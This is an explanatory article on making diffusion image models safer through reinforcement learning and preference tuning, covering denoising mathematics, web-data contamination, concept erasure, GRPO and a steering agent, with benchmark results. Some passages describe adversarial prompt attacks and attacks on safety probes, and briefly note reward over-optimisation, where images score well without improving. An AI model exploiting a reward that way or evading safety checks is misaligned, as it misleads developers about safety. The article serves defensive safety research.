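# Safety fine-tuning of diffusion image models with reinforcement learning and contrastive alignment, and its limits

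## How diffusion models make images and where safety can be added

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from an image of random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is the best-known model with public weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model draws. Developers train these models on images from the web, so the models learn to draw sexual, violent and hateful scenes along with landscapes and portraits.

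Safety fine-tuning trains a finished model further so that it stops producing unsafe images. In methods based on reinforcement learning, a program gives each generated image a score, called the reward, and training makes high-reward images more likely. Contrastive alignment instead makes safe images more likely relative to unsafe ones. Both approaches change how the model removes noise.

### From noise to picture

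Training starts with real pictures and spoils them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that a simple version of this procedure yields high-quality images. It takes a training image $x_0$, picks a step $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, and mixes the image with noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so $x_1$ looks like the original and $x_{1000}$ like television static. A neural network, the denoiser, receives the spoiled image and the step number and returns an estimate of the noise, written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss measures how wrong the estimate is:

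$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\,\right]$$

The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, averaged over images, steps and noise. It has no term for what a picture shows. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. The exact derivation gives each step its own weight in the sum. Ho and colleagues got better pictures by dropping those weights, which puts more emphasis on the noisier images, where the task is harder.

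Generation runs the other way. The program draws an image of pure noise, $x_T$, and asks the denoiser for an estimate. It subtracts a fraction of the estimated noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the value for step $t$ alone, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these values up to step $t$, and $\sigma_t z$ is fresh noise, added at every step except the last. Sampling takes many steps because predicting a whole image from noise in one step is too hard, though later samplers use only around 50. The sequence of partly denoised images from $x_T$ to $x_0$ is the denoising path, along which coarse structure appears before detail.

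The random starting noise is called the seed. The same prompt gives a different image with another seed, so a prompt rarely produces only safe or only unsafe images. An evaluation has to generate several images per prompt to estimate how often they are unsafe.

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described the design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. To save computation, a separate network compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers, the denoiser works on that grid, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. Inside the denoiser, a mechanism called cross-attention lets each region of the picture draw on the vectors of the relevant words. The loss has the same form as before, but the denoiser, now written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, also receives the encoded prompt $c$.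 Early versions of Stable Diffusion take their text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

A denoiser with a prompt often follows it only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed a remedy that has become standard. During training they removed the prompt at random from some examples, so that one network learned to denoise both with and without text. During generation the program runs the denoiser both ways and exaggerates the difference:

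$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

A larger guidance scale $w$ improves individual pictures but reduces the variety among them. Guidance doesn't change the model's weights, and the same formula can push a picture away from a text prompt as well as towards one.

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are flow matching models. *ConceptAttention*, a 2025 paper on how these networks represent concepts, describes both as rectified flows, which are flow matching models with straight paths. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) mix image and noise along a straight line, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and train the network to predict the velocity along that line, $\epsilon-x_0$, instead of the noise. Generation starts from noise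 and follows the velocity back to an image. A straight path needs fewer steps than a curved one and accumulates less error. In the basic form, no noise is added during generation, so the seed and the prompt determine the whole path. Flow matching is still closely related to diffusion. Esser and colleagues rewrite their loss as noise prediction with a different weight on each noise level, and Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, treat both kinds of model as ways of learning one velocity field that carries noise to data.

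### Why models trained on the web draw unsafe images

Because the loss favours whatever reproduces the training images, the choice of those images matters a great deal. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of links to web images with their captions. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION-5B's makers took image links and alternative text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and used CLIP to compare each image with its text. They also tagged sexual images automatically. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that the tagger recognised 96.45 percent of the sexual images and wrongly flagged 7.96 percent of the harmless ones. Across billions of images, those rates would leave many sexual images untagged and many harmless ones wrongly tagged.

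*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) notes that LAION-5B's makers left the tagged images in the dataset for research, and that Stable Diffusion's developers trained on its English part, over 2.32 billion pairs, without removing them. After links to suspected child sexual abuse material were discovered in the dataset, the organisation behind it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 fewer links. This revision targeted illegal material and was not meant to remove legal pornography or gore.

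Schramowski and colleagues traced one association from the dataset to the generated images. Of the 100 images in the dataset closest to the phrase "japanese body", 90 percent contained explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22 percent across 50 countries. They then used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each country from the same two-word pattern. Over 75 percent of the images for Japan contained nudity, while the average was 35 percent. The phrase does not mention nudity, but the denoiser had learned to associate the two from the English-speaking web.

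The same happens with longer prompts. The team collected 4,703 prompts written by real users and measured the toxicity of their wording with an automated tool. Only 1.5 percent counted as toxic, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 39 percent of the time. The team had searched for prompts whose images lay close to unsafe keywords, so the 39 percent figure does not estimate the rate in everyday use, but it does show that a prompt's wording is a poor guide to the image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, but the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) still lists explicit or violent output without explicit prompting among the faults of diffusion models.

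### Four places to intervene

A developer can act on the training data, on the prompt, on the finished image or on the weights.

Cleaning the training data addresses the problem at its source, and the makers of Stable Diffusion 3 used detectors to remove explicit sexual content before training. But filtering billions of images is expensive, and it must be repeated if another concept becomes a concern after training. Schramowski and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had rigorously filtered sexual images but not the text encoder's data, and found that the biased associations were weaker but still present. They advise against removing all unsafe material, arguing that a model can only steer away from something it has some representation of. That argument suits their own method, which depends on such a representation, but it carries less weight for a developer who would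 be content with a model that cannot draw the material at all.

A prompt filter refuses requests that contain forbidden words. The 1.5 percent figure shows how much such a filter would miss on prompts like those above. An output check examines the finished picture, which is more relevant than the prompt. Stable Diffusion came with such a check, a classifier that withholds images it classifies as unsafe. But when Schramowski and colleagues tried a public website that offered Stable Diffusion, they received images that this classifier would have withheld.

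Whoever ran that website could leave out the classifier because it is a separate program, and the same is true of a prompt filter. On a company's own server, users can reach the denoiser only through these checks. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the denoiser without these checks, and it draws what it drew before they were added. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) argues that output filters leave the model unchanged and offer little protection when users have direct access to it.

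Steering during generation changes the picture as it forms, but it has the same weakness, because it is part of the generation code and a user can run other code without it. Safe Latent Diffusion, by Schramowski and colleagues, adds a term to the guidance formula that moves the picture away from a fixed list of unsafe things (hate, violence, nudity and so on) wherever the user's prompt starts to move the picture toward them. In its strongest setting, the method cut the share of inappropriate images from 39 to 9 percent, and the team suspects that many of the remaining 9 percent were false alarms.

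Safety tuning changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the tuned model gets a denoiser that is less likely to draw the unwanted images, whatever software they use with it. Kumar and colleagues therefore call changing the weights the most practical strategy. The protection is not permanent, because anyone can train public weights further, and even training on harmless images can bring suppressed content back.

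### Deleting a concept or preferring an image

Most early work on the weights was concept erasure, which edits or retrains them so that the model can no longer generate a named concept on request. Three such methods recur as baselines in later comparisons. ESD, from 2023, fine-tunes the denoiser to suppress a target concept. Its ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the image, while ESD-u works on the predictions the denoiser makes without a prompt. UCE, from 2024, makes a structured edit that suppresses the target and tries to leave unrelated concepts unchanged. RECE, also from 2024, is one of a group of refinements that aim to preserve harmless content better.

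Researchers classify these methods differently. Kumar and colleagues treat all three as edits of the model's parameters. In *SPQR*, a benchmark of safety methods, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) place RECE among methods that alter the encoded prompt before it reaches cross-attention, ESD among those that dampen the attention itself, and UCE among those that update parameters so that the change persists. For the comparisons ahead, the important point is that all three require someone to specify in advance which concept to remove.

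Reward and preference tuning instead train the generator using judgments about which output is better. In the scheme Lamba and colleagues describe, people or a trusted program compare images made from the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the generator then trains to score higher while staying close to the original model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on the preferred and rejected images. A developer can also write the reward by hand or take it from an existing classifier.

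This difference matters for innocent prompts that can produce unsafe images. If the cause is an association that no word in the prompt names, there may be no obvious concept to erase, but the finished picture can still be judged. Comparisons can also express degrees, such as preferring a clothed figure to a nude one, and can include quality and fidelity to the prompt. However, the results depend on whoever or whatever does the judging. A reward only approximates what people want, and heavy training against it can produce images that score well without being better. Erasure methods have no reward model to exploit, though they can damage neighbouring concepts.

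Both approaches can use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which avoids retraining a whole network. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product the program adds to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, and together they hold 16,000. Having fewer numbers to train makes LoRA attractive to ordinary users too. Alam and colleagues describe personalisation, new styles and new subject areas as routine reasons to adapt a released model this way. Such later training is called benign fine-tuning when the images are harmless and nobody intends to weaken safety.

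### Test sets, judges and quality scores

Schramowski and colleagues collected the 4,703 prompts in I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), the most common test set in this field. They chose 26 keywords and phrases for seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they took the prompts for up to 250 matching images in a public gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures, then removed duplicates. I2P therefore tests models on prompts from real users who were not trying to defeat a safety-tuned model.

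Ring-A-Bell is a set of adversarial prompts built to draw unsafe images out of models that are supposed to withhold them. A method that does well on I2P can still do badly on Ring-A-Bell. Papers usually report results on such sets as an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that still yield an unsafe image.

Tens of thousands of images are too many to check by hand, so automated tools label them. NudeNet detects exposed body parts. Q16 covers a wide range of inappropriate content and tends to flag too many images. LLaVA-Guard builds on a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. Alam and colleagues use it instead of Q16, whose reliability they doubt.

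The measured rate of inappropriate images depends on which classifiers judge the images and how they are configured. Schramowski and colleagues counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it, and they set NudeNet to count only exposed genitalia. They reported a rate of 39 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Kumar and colleagues reported 48.9 percent for the same model. Because differences between papers may come from how the rate was measured, a drop within one paper is more informative.

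Three further scores track what happens to harmless pictures. The CLIP score measures whether an image fits its prompt. It is the cosine of the angle between the CLIP vector of the image, $f_I$, and that of the text, $f_T$:

$$\text{CLIP score} = \frac{f_I\cdot f_T}{\|f_I\|\,\|f_T\|}$$

Higher is better. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a whole batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every image into a vector, and the formula compares the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the generated vectors ($g$) with those of the real ones ($r$):

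$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better because it means the two batches of images are more alike, but FID does not always match human judgment. Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting raised FID from 14.43 to 18.76, a clearly worse score, yet about 64 percent of participants in a user study rated the steered images as good as the originals or better.

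GenEval is a more specific test that checks whether an image contains the one or two objects named in the prompt, in the right number, colour and position, and whether each colour belongs to the right object. Esser and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 0.97 for single objects, 0.04 for position and 0.43 overall, while their largest model scores 0.74 overall after preference tuning. A safety-tuned version of an old model can therefore match the original's GenEval score while still placing most objects wrongly, as the original did.

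## Treating denoising as a series of decisions that can be rewarded or penalised

A judge such as NudeNet labels a finished picture, but training has to change the denoiser, which built that picture over dozens of small steps. Reinforcement learning turns the label into a reward and makes the steps that led to a high reward more likely. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues) and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues) independently applied this idea to large text-to-image models in 2023. Both treat each denoising step as a decision and give the reward only once the image is finished. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the field in these terms.

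### The probability of a denoising path

Training a model to make good images more likely requires computing how likely it already is to produce them. This is infeasible for a diffusion model, because it means adding up the probabilities of the countless denoising paths that could have led to the same image. Black and colleagues instead use the probabilities of individual denoising steps, which are easy to compute.

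In the generation formula of the previous section, the program calculates the next image from the denoiser's estimate and then adds fresh noise, $\sigma_t z$. Let $\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ stand for everything before the noise. The next image is then a random draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with its centre at $\mu_\theta$ and a spread of $\sigma_t$:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

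The logarithm of this probability has a simple form:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{const}$$

A step is more probable the closer it lands to the centre. The program has both images in memory, so it can compute this for every step that adds noise. Each step depends only on the prompt and the image just before it, so the probabilities multiply along the path and their logarithms add:

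$$\log p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)=\log p(x_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

The first term is the probability of the seed, which does not depend on the weights. The sum is the log-probability of one path. Kumar and colleagues write it as the log-probability of the finished image, which is imprecise because another path could lead to the same image.

### From reward to update

Training should raise the average reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb E[r(x_0,c)]$, where $r$ is the score of the finished image. The average is a sum over all possible paths, each path's reward multiplied by its probability. Changing the weights alters how probable a path is but not what its picture scores, so the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) acts only on the probability. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ then turns the result back into an average over paths that the model really generates:

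$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{\text{paths}} r\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta=\sum_{\text{paths}} p_\theta\, r\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta=\mathbb E\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, a program generates a batch of images, scores them, and averages the expression in brackets.

At a single denoising step, the gradient of the log-probability is the gap $x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta$, divided by $\sigma_t^2$ and multiplied by the gradient of $\mu_\theta$, the denoiser's prediction. The gap is the random noise added at that step, which pushed the image away from the prediction in some direction. If the finished image earns a positive reward, the update moves the prediction in that direction, and if the reward is negative, it moves the prediction the opposite way. Over many images, the directions that tend to help add up and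 the irrelevant ones mostly cancel.

The formula doesn't use the derivative of the reward, so any program that returns a number can supply the reward, including a nudity detector or an online moderation service. Fan and colleagues decided against the alternative, differentiating through the reward model and the whole chain of denoising steps, because it takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable.

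Black and colleagues call their method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). In each round, it generates 256 images with the current model, then updates the denoiser but not the text encoder. It therefore learns from new images every round, although Kumar and colleagues list it among offline methods, which learn from images made in advance. The original experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and did not address safety. The rewards were the image's compressed file size, a predicted aesthetic rating, and the similarity between the prompt and a description of the image by LLaVA, a vision-language model. On file size and aesthetics, DDPO beat a simpler approach that keeps the ordinary denoising loss and gives more weight to the model's own high-scoring images. Training for aesthetics on prompts about 45 common animals also raised the scores of images of other animals and, to a lesser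 degree, everyday objects.

### A penalty for drifting from the reference model

Heavy training on a reward can cost the denoiser skills that the reward ignores. DPOK, the method of Fan and colleagues, therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The natural measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Ideally it would compare the finished images of the two models, but this runs into the same sum over paths as before. Fan and colleagues prove that the divergence between finished images is never larger than the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, so they penalise that sum:

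$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0|c)\big)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

Each term is easy to compute because both models make Gaussian steps with the same variance, so the divergence reduces to $\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$. The tuned and original denoisers receive the same partly denoised image, and the penalty grows with the difference between their predictions. Separate weights on the reward and the penalty set the balance between them.

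Fan and colleagues trained LoRA weights on Stable Diffusion 1.5 using ImageReward, a reward model that predicts human ratings. On the prompt "A green colored rabbit", training without the penalty could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes, while training with it produced high reward and aesthetic scores. When they trained on 104 prompts at once, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55, and the aesthetic score stayed about the same (5.39 to 5.43).

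Another of their tests resembles the safety problem more closely. For the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. Training on this prompt raised its ImageReward score from −0.52 to 1.12, and the model drew flowers. As with the nudity that Stable Diffusion associated with Japan, the unwanted content appeared without being requested. Scoring the finished picture was enough to correct it, though the test covered only one prompt, the same one used in training.

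The value of the penalty is disputed. Black and colleagues left it out, and DDPO scored higher on four of DPOK's prompts than the figures reported for DPOK. To guard against reward over-optimisation, in which scores rise while images get worse, they picked the last version of the model before its images deteriorated, a choice that requires someone to inspect them.

### Scoring each image against its group

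The plain policy gradient is noisy. If a judge gives every image a score between 0 and 1, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled path, and only the differences between these pushes carry information. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, the score expected for that prompt. The result, called the advantage, is how much better or worse than expected the image turned out. DDPO uses a running average of each prompt's scores as the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, normally trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected score.

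Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from work on language models and needs no critic. The program generates a group of $G$ images from the same prompt and scores each against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four images from one prompt receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, where a higher reward means a safer image, their mean reward is 0.5 and they differ from it by 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.3. The squared differences average 0.095, so the standard deviation is about 0.308. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.30, 0.65, −0.97 and −0.97. The update makes the first two denoising paths more probable and the last two less probable. The advantages add up to zero, so whenever some are positive, others must be negative. They also depend only on the relative differences between rewards,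 so rewards of 0.09, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.02 would give the same advantages.

Generating images takes most of the time, so it pays to make several updates from one batch. After the first update, however, the images come from a slightly outdated model. The correction is a probability ratio for each step, which says how much more or less likely the current model is to take the step than the model that generated it:

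$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_\theta(x^i_{t-1}\mid x^i_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x^i_{t-1}\mid x^i_t,c)}$$

GRPO then maximises the following quantity, averaged over images and steps, minus the KL penalty:

$$\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the objective for the image with advantage 1.30 stops growing once a step has become 10 percent more probable. For an image with advantage −0.97, it stops growing once the step has become 10 percent less probable. If an update has moved a step's probability in the wrong direction, taking the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the full correction still applies. DDPO uses the same clipping method, taken from PPO, with a very small $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001.

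Kumar and colleagues chose GRPO for safety training because it normalises rewards. They argue that rewards for unsafe prompts tend to be larger and more variable than rewards for harmless ones, so updates without normalisation overcorrect and damage unrelated content. GRPO removes this difference in scale by comparing each image only with others from the same prompt.

### Prompts that give only unsafe images

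Now suppose all four images are equally unsafe and each gets a reward of 0.1, the lowest possible. The mean is also 0.1, so every difference from it is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so Kumar and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All four advantages are then exactly zero, and the reward produces no update to the denoiser even though every image is unsafe.

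The plain policy gradient is also zero when every path from a prompt earns the same reward. It equals that reward multiplied by the average of $\nabla\log p_\theta$, which is always zero because the probabilities of all paths must add up to one however the weights change. Penalising every image by 100 instead of 1 makes no difference, because a policy gradient can only shift probability from lower-reward paths to higher-reward ones. GRPO makes the signal exactly zero in each group with equal rewards, whereas the plain version adds random noise that averages to zero.

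The KL penalty still applies to a prompt for which the reference model generated unsafe images, and in that case it works against safety. If training on other prompts has already moved the denoiser away from its original behaviour, the penalty pulls it back towards the reference model.

So the method learns least from the prompts that most need fixing. Larger groups help when safe images are rare but possible. If one image in 20 is safe and the judge labels each image only as safe or unsafe, a group of four includes a safe image about 19 percent of the time. A group of 20 includes one about 64 percent of the time. Larger groups don't help if the model never produces a safe image for the prompt, whatever the seed.

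A graded judge can give different scores to images that a yes-or-no judge would score the same. Rewards of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11 give advantages of about −0.58 for the first three images and 1.73 for the last. The last image is therefore reinforced more strongly than the best image in the earlier example, although it is still unsafe. The model can improve step by step if the extra 0.01 reflects a slightly less explicit scene, but if the difference is a scoring error, training reinforces that error just as strongly.

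A model can also improve on a prompt by training on others. Before Black and colleagues trained their model to follow prompts more faithfully, it never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike". They judged that training on this prompt alone would probably never have helped, since there was no success to reward, but that the model could improve on it through what it learned from other prompts. A safety trainer would likewise want to mix prompts that always fail with related ones that sometimes succeed, though whether the improvement carries over would need to be tested.

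### Adding randomness to flow matching models

This approach depends on the random noise added at each step. A basic flow matching model adds none, so the seed and the prompt fix the whole path. Training then has no useful probabilities to raise or lower, and the images within a group differ only because of their seeds.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding noise to the steps and correcting for it. With $v_\theta$ for the predicted velocity and $h$ for the size of a step, their rule is

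$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\left[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon\right]+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z,\qquad \hat\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$$

Without the two terms in $\sigma_t$, this is the ordinary step along the velocity. The last term adds noise, and the term with $\hat\epsilon$, the model's current estimate of the noise in the image, removes a matching amount. Individual paths now differ, but at every noise level the images as a whole keep the same distribution as in the original model. Each step is again a Gaussian draw, so the formulas for the path probability, the ratio and the KL penalty still apply.

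To save time, Liu and colleagues used only 10 denoising steps during training and went back to 40 afterwards. The rougher training images were still good enough to learn from. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, accuracy on GenEval rose from 63 to 95 percent, and accuracy at writing requested text inside a picture rose from 59 to 92 percent. The reward for the GenEval task came from the benchmark's own scoring method, so the 95 percent measures how closely the method can fit a target it trains on, though the test prompts were new. In a third task, which used a reward model of human preferences, training without the KL penalty made the images for a given prompt nearly identical. With a suitable penalty, the model reached the same reward and kept its quality, but training took longer.

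These results concern counting, spelling and taste, but they matter for safety because the algorithm doesn't depend on what the reward measures, so a safety score can replace the GenEval score. Designing such a score is a separate problem.

### One reward for fifty steps

A single reward at the end doesn't show which steps led to it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the advantage in GRPO has the same value at every step. If a picture is unsafe after 50 steps, training makes all 50 less probable, including those that drew a harmless background.

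Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, argue against giving every denoising step equal credit for the final reward. Early steps settle the layout and late ones sharpen edges, but equal credit ignores this difference. It also reinforces a harmful step when later steps repair the damage and the final score is good. The paper shows two denoising paths whose estimated rewards dip at different points and still end at roughly 0.90.

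The second fault is less serious than it sounds, because the policy gradient is still correct on average. Across many images, a bad denoising step that later steps only sometimes correct will have a lower average reward than a good one. However, training needs many images before that difference becomes clear, which takes considerable computation when each image requires dozens of passes through a large network.

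Savani and colleagues estimate the finished picture at every step, score the estimate, and credit each step with the change in score. If a path's estimated safety goes from 0.6 to 0.3 and then to 0.9, the first step gets −0.3 and the second +0.6, whereas uniform credit would have rewarded both. The changes along a path add up to the difference between the last and first scores, so the overall goal remains the same. All images in a group also start from the same seed, so any difference between them comes from the denoising steps. With a reward for human preference, this method learned faster than Flow-GRPO and reached a higher score. The largest changes in reward came in the early steps.

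### An agent that steers a frozen model

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) applies step-by-step rewards to safety while keeping the image model's weights frozen. Reinforcement learning instead trains a separate small network, the agent, which intervenes while the image forms. The agent has about 0.8 million parameters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 and 0.9 million for Stable Diffusion 3. It acts at every fifth step in a run of 50 denoising steps.

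At each of these points the program first estimates where the path is heading. It rearranges the formula that mixes image and noise to get an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

With 15 steps left, these estimates already closely resemble the final picture (the cosine similarity between their CLIP vectors is above 0.90). A safety probe, a network of about 0.4 million parameters, then scores how unsafe the estimate is. Han and Lee trained the probe to imitate a weighted average of scores from NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, using 5,000 paths from the frozen model. The probe takes the compressed grid as input, which avoids decoding an image and calling an outside service each time.

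Next the program works out what to remove. It runs the denoiser without a prompt, with the user's prompt, and with a prompt that names unsafe concepts. Subtracting the first result from the other two gives a prompt direction $\Delta^c$ and an unsafe direction $\Delta^u$, each a long list of numbers. A mask keeps only the positions where both have the same sign and the unsafe value is at least 0.05 in size. At those positions the program uses the smaller of the two magnitudes; everywhere else it uses zero. If the prompt direction is 0.4 at some position and the unsafe direction is 0.1, the result is 0.1. If the unsafe direction is −0.3, the result is zero, because the prompt isn't pushing the picture that way. With $d_t$ for the masked direction, the new noise estimate is

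$$\tilde\epsilon_t=\epsilon_t^{\text{base}}-\kappa\,a_t\,d_t$$

where $\epsilon_t^{\text{base}}$ is the usual estimate with guidance and $\kappa$ is fixed at 3. The agent chooses only $a_t$, a strength between 0 and 1. Safe Latent Diffusion applies a fixed rule instead. Since the guidance scale is 7.5, even full strength removes at most 40 percent of the prompt's push at any position.

The reward for each intervention is the drop in the unsafe score since the last check, minus small penalties for intervening strongly and for moving the image away from where it would have gone. Drops late in the process count up to ten times as much as early ones, because early estimates are less reliable. But Savani and colleagues found that early steps change the reward most, so a designer has to weigh the greater effect of early steps against the greater reliability of late estimates. A final reward adds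 the finished image's aesthetic rating and CLIP score and subtracts its unsafe score. Training uses PPO with a critic.

This design also helps with prompts that produce only unsafe images. The agent already has a direction away from unsafe content, and any reduction in the score earns a reward, even if the image remains unsafe. It therefore doesn't have to wait for random noise to produce a safe image by chance.

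Han and Lee trained the agents on 1,400 prompts from I2P and 1,400 captions of ordinary photographs. They tested them on 647 other I2P prompts, one image per prompt, and on versions of those prompts altered by four published attack methods. The table shows the percentage of unsafe images and, for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the FID. SAFREE is a filter that needs no training.

| Method | SD 1.5, I2P | SD 1.5, adversarial | SD 1.5, FID | SD 3, I2P | SD 3, adversarial |
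|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41 | 49 | 14.43 | 44 | 52 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 23 | 20 | 18.79 | 24 | 25 |
| SAFREE | 21 | 20 | 17.12 | 23 | 23 |
| UCE | 23 | 30 | 16.44 | – | – |
| RECE | 31 | 30 | 16.97 | – | – |
| Han and Lee's agent | 21 | 17 | 15.76 | 23 | 19 |

The agent roughly halves the rate of unsafe images on I2P and cuts it by almost two thirds on adversarial prompts, while worsening FID less than the other methods do. It is only slightly safer than SAFREE. The two tie on ordinary I2P prompts in these figures, although another table in the paper gives the agent 19 percent instead of 21 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the rates for the seven categories also average 19. With 647 images, a rate of 20 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. However, Han and Lee report that the agent's unsafe scores are significantly lower than SAFREE's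 on all three models when compared prompt by prompt.

The same detectors supplied the training reward and the test scores, which could have inflated the agent's results. Han and Lee therefore repeated the test with Q16, which was not used in training. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the agent's rates were 20 percent on I2P and 18 percent on adversarial prompts, compared with 23 and 22 percent for SAFREE, so the advantage does not come only from fitting the training detectors. None of the competing methods is a model tuned with rewards or preferences, so the experiments can't show whether steering a frozen model works better than training its weights by reinforcement learning.

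Han and Lee's results give evidence on credit assignment. When they removed the step rewards and kept only the final one, the share of unsafe images rose from 19 to 31 percent on I2P and from 17 to 29 percent on adversarial prompts, which is worse than Safe Latent Diffusion achieves without any learning. Removing the final reward instead barely affected safety but raised FID from 15.76 to 18.43. Intervening at every sixth step instead of every fifth raised the unsafe rate on I2P from 21 to 34 percent.

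Han and Lee also tested attacks that interfere with the image partway through generation, using 200 sexual prompts. The agent's rate of unsafe images was 28 percent when the interference came early, 33 percent in the middle and 48 percent late, when few steps remained to correct it. Safe Latent Diffusion's rates were 51, 58 and 61 percent. In a separate test, attacks aimed at both the probe and the agent raised the agent's rate to 35 percent. The probe imitates two detectors and misses what they miss, and a single strength along one direction may not be enough for a prompt that mixes several kinds of unsafe content.

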